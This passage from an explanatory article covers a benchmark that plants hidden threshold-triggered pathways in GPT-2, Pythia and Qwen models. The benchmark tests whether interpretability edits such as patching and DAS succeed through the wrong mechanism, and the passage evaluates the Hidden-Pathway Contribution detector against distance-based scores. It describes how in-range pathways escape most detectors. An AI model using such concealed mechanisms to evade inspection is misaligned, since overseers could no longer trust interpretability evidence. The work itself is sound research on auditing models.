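Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the coordinates in the copying network makes the "illusory" direction look like the real one, and vice versa. Their case for GPT-2 therefore relies on earlier evidence about which components perform the computation. The argument is hard to settle in an ordinary network because nobody knows the true mechanism for certain.

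### Planting pathways to get known answers

In September 2026, Liu and Chen avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four real language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The benchmark covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 edits. Its two tasks are choosing between "he" and "she", as described earlier, and choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun.

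Each planted unit reads the input to an MLP a few layers after the edit, $\tilde x$, and computes

$$a = \max\big(0,\; u^\top \tilde x - b\big),$$

where $u$ is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u^\top \tilde x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore off for all of these prompts and the model's answers don't change, but an edit that pushes $\tilde x$ past the threshold turns it on.

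Each configuration has 24 planted units. Half of them read directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so an edit can reach them by overshooting. The others read directions in which natural activations barely vary. Half of the units push towards the answer that would confirm the researcher's hypothesis, or towards a random answer if their direction carries no information about the class. The rest push in random directions. There are four kinds of pathway:

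- **Silent** pathways are new units that write directly to the output.
- **Hijack** pathways add to the activity of one existing MLP unit.
- **Distributed** pathways spread this extra activity over 64 existing units.
- **In-range** pathways are the clipped 128-unit signals described earlier, in which only the combination is unnatural.

The first three kinds show up in individual units, because at least one unit takes a value that it never has on natural prompts. In-range pathways are harder to detect, because every unit stays within its natural range.

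To label an edit, Liu and Chen run the model with the planted pathways on and then off, and record the margin, the difference in logits between the two answers. Suppose an edit is meant to make the margin positive, and the margin is 4 with the pathways on. If the margin is −1 with them off, the edit is a wrong-mechanism success, because the intended answer depends on the pathways. If the margin is 1.5 with them off, Liu and Chen call the case pathway-dominated, because the pathways supply more than half of the original margin, but the model still gives the intended answer without them.

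The edits include full patches, mean-difference vectors at many strengths, DAS directions, and mixtures of DAS and random directions. The DAS directions come from both the original model and the model with planted pathways. A restricted version of DAS must avoid the main directions of natural variation and the direction that DAS finds in the original model. If the genuine signal lies within those excluded directions, restricted DAS can succeed only through another mechanism.

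### Why distance from natural activations fails

The most relevant comparison is among successful edits, because researchers would cite these as evidence. On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour distance and local PCA distance had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for detecting wrong-mechanism successes, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and kind of pathway.

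On the pronoun task, wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer, by both distances, to the natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest this may be because smaller edits were enough to trigger the pathways, but they don't test this explanation, for example by comparing edits of equal length.

The copying network shows that the explanation can work. The illusory patch moves the activation by 2.8 and leaves it 2.4 from the line of natural activations. The genuine patch of the third unit moves it by 4 and leaves it 2.8 from the line. Both patches give an output of 5, but the genuine one is less realistic when judged by distance.

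Without known answers, a researcher couldn't tell whether to reverse the score. Reversing it would turn an AUROC of 0.21 into 0.79, but on the agreement task in the two Pythia models, the same distances had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.62.

The same distances appear to perform better when the test includes failed edits. Nearest-neighbour distance detected pathway-dominated edits among all edits with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.84. Very unnatural activations tend to trigger the pathways, but this doesn't help to decide which successful edits to trust.

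### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's alternative tests whether the answer depends on unusual activity in later layers. They call it Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), and it takes four steps:

1. Run natural prompts for each class. For every later MLP unit, record its natural range, as defined earlier, at the final token.
2. Make the edit, and note the answer and the margin $M$.
3. Run the edited model again, forcing each later unit into its natural range for the class of that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the one before.
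4. Measure the new margin $M_{\text{clamp}}$ and compute

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \operatorname{sign}(M)\,(M - M_{\text{clamp}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |M|}.$$

If the margin drops from 4 to 1 and the median natural margin is 3, HPC is 1. This means that activity outside the natural ranges supplied as much margin as a typical natural prompt has in total. The method requires natural prompts and access to the model, but no examples of bad edits.

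In the toy network with three ReLU units, unit 3 is always zero on natural class-A inputs, so clamping it to its natural range removes the entire sum of 0.5 in case 1. In case 2, clamping changes nothing because every unit is already within its range. Unlike projection, clamping distinguishes an edit that uses the silent unit from one that doesn't.

HPC is also zero for null-space departures, because they leave later activity unchanged. Liu and Chen checked this on a small synthetic network, setting each score's cut-off to catch 90 per cent of harmful edits. The site distances, which use only the edited activation, wrongly flagged between 93 and 100 per cent of harmless null-space edits. Algorithm 1 flagged 4 per cent of them, and HPC flagged none.

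The next table gives the range of AUROCs across the four language models and both tasks, again among successful edits only. Downstream distance, a simpler score, measures how far later MLP activations lie from the principal subspace of natural activations with the same answer. The method in the last row projects each later layer's activations onto a local subspace fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations with that answer, then clamps.

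| Score | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Algorithm 1 | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Downstream distance | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with local projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

HPC worked well on visible pathways in every model, partly because of the benchmark's design. Liu and Chen define the correct label by switching the pathways off, and for silent pathways, forcing the new units back to zero does almost the same thing. They therefore describe the visible pathways as a sanity check. Hijack and distributed pathways are a somewhat stronger test because they use units that are also active naturally. On these pathways, a version of HPC that silences only normally inactive units had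 AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.77.

When failed edits were included, downstream distance had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.99 on visible pathways, which is better than one might expect from HPC's margin over it. Among successful edits alone, its AUROCs fell to between 0.57 and 0.94. Later activity can be unusual without contributing to the answer, and only the clamping step measures that contribution.

Clamping mostly fails on in-range pathways because there is almost nothing to clamp. HPC's 0.94 in the table comes from the agreement task in GPT-2, and elsewhere it scored between 0.39 and 0.70. Adding the local projection raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on the Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen. On the pronoun task, it reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, where no score was reliably better than chance. Projection also carries the risk seen in the toy network, where it removed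 the answer whether or not the edit had used a silent unit.

The individual figures are not precise to two decimal places. Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU with the same code and random seed. Wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 successful edits to 66 of 853, and the AUROC of Algorithm 1 fell from 0.72 to 0.51. The gap between HPC and local PCA distance on visible pathways was much more stable. Averaged over configurations, it was at least 0.26 for every seed in the three larger models.

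### DAS finds the planted pathways

DAS optimises for the intended output, so it can learn to use a hidden pathway if that is easier than using the model's own mechanism. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models with visible pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes were pathway-dominated. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen.

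On the pronoun task in GPT-2, restricted DAS still succeeded on 12 to 26 per cent of examples with visible pathways, and all of those successes were pathway-dominated. A high success rate for a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction. DAS relied much less on in-range pathways, perhaps because the clipping makes them harder for the optimiser to exploit.

Liu and Chen also tried to steer DAS away from the pathways by adding downstream distance to its training objective as a penalty. In GPT-2, on the pronoun task with visible pathways, this worked well for ordinary DAS:

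| | Success rate | Pathway-dominated share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94–98% | 98.5–100% |
| DAS with penalty | 87–89% | 4.5–4.7% |
| Restricted DAS | 34.5–66% | 100% |
| Restricted DAS with penalty | 17–41% | 92–100% |

With the penalty, ordinary DAS found a direction that works through the model's own computation, though its success rate fell slightly. Restricted DAS succeeded less often with the penalty, but nearly all of its remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways. The penalty can favour the genuine mechanism when the search can reach it, but it can't make a search in the wrong subspace trustworthy. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2, with edits at one early layer.

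### Unmodified models

Planting pathways in a model tests what a detector can find but doesn't measure how often such pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen looked for natural ones by applying HPC to the same four models without the planted pathways. They included Makelov and colleagues' name-completion task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. They counted successful edits with an HPC above 1, meaning that activity outside the natural ranges supplied more than a typical margin.

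For full patches, mean-difference vectors, DAS and DAS mixed with random directions, the share was at most 0.8 per cent in every model and task. Restricted DAS succeeded fairly often in Pythia-6.9B when it had to avoid only one principal component and the original DAS direction. None of its 2,232 successes there had an HPC above 1. Liu and Chen think the genuine signal probably extends beyond a few directions, so restricted DAS could still find it. This supports a warning from Wu and colleagues' side of the debate that success in an unexpected subspace need not be an illusion.

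Qwen was the exception, with an HPC above 1 in 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task under the same restriction. Some reached about 6. All the successes with an HPC above 1 came from edits at the final token, and they involved normally active units that went outside their usual range, not normally silent ones. Their local PCA distances were 2.5 to 7 times those of full patches at the same place, so the distance would have given a useful warning here.

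Liu and Chen call these edits candidates because they can't switch off an unknown pathway to check. Clamping can also exaggerate how much an answer depends on unusual activity, since later layers may respond to the clamping itself. Still, these edits most need a closer look before anyone cites them as evidence about Qwen's mechanism.

The low rates elsewhere apply to a narrow setting. The planted benchmark covers two template-based tasks, and the largest model has 7 billion parameters. HPC needs a small set of possible answers to select natural runs with the same answer. It clamps only MLP units at the final token, so it doesn't cover pathways through attention or other positions. In the two largest models, Liu and Chen analysed only every second MLP layer after the edit.

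They also ran a positive control, applying the same threshold to wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. It flagged 80 to 94 per cent of the successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used in-range ones. For the pronoun task in Pythia-6.9B, the in-range rate was 0.3 per cent, so even if all 780 restricted DAS successes on this task had relied on in-range pathways, the check would have flagged only about two of them.
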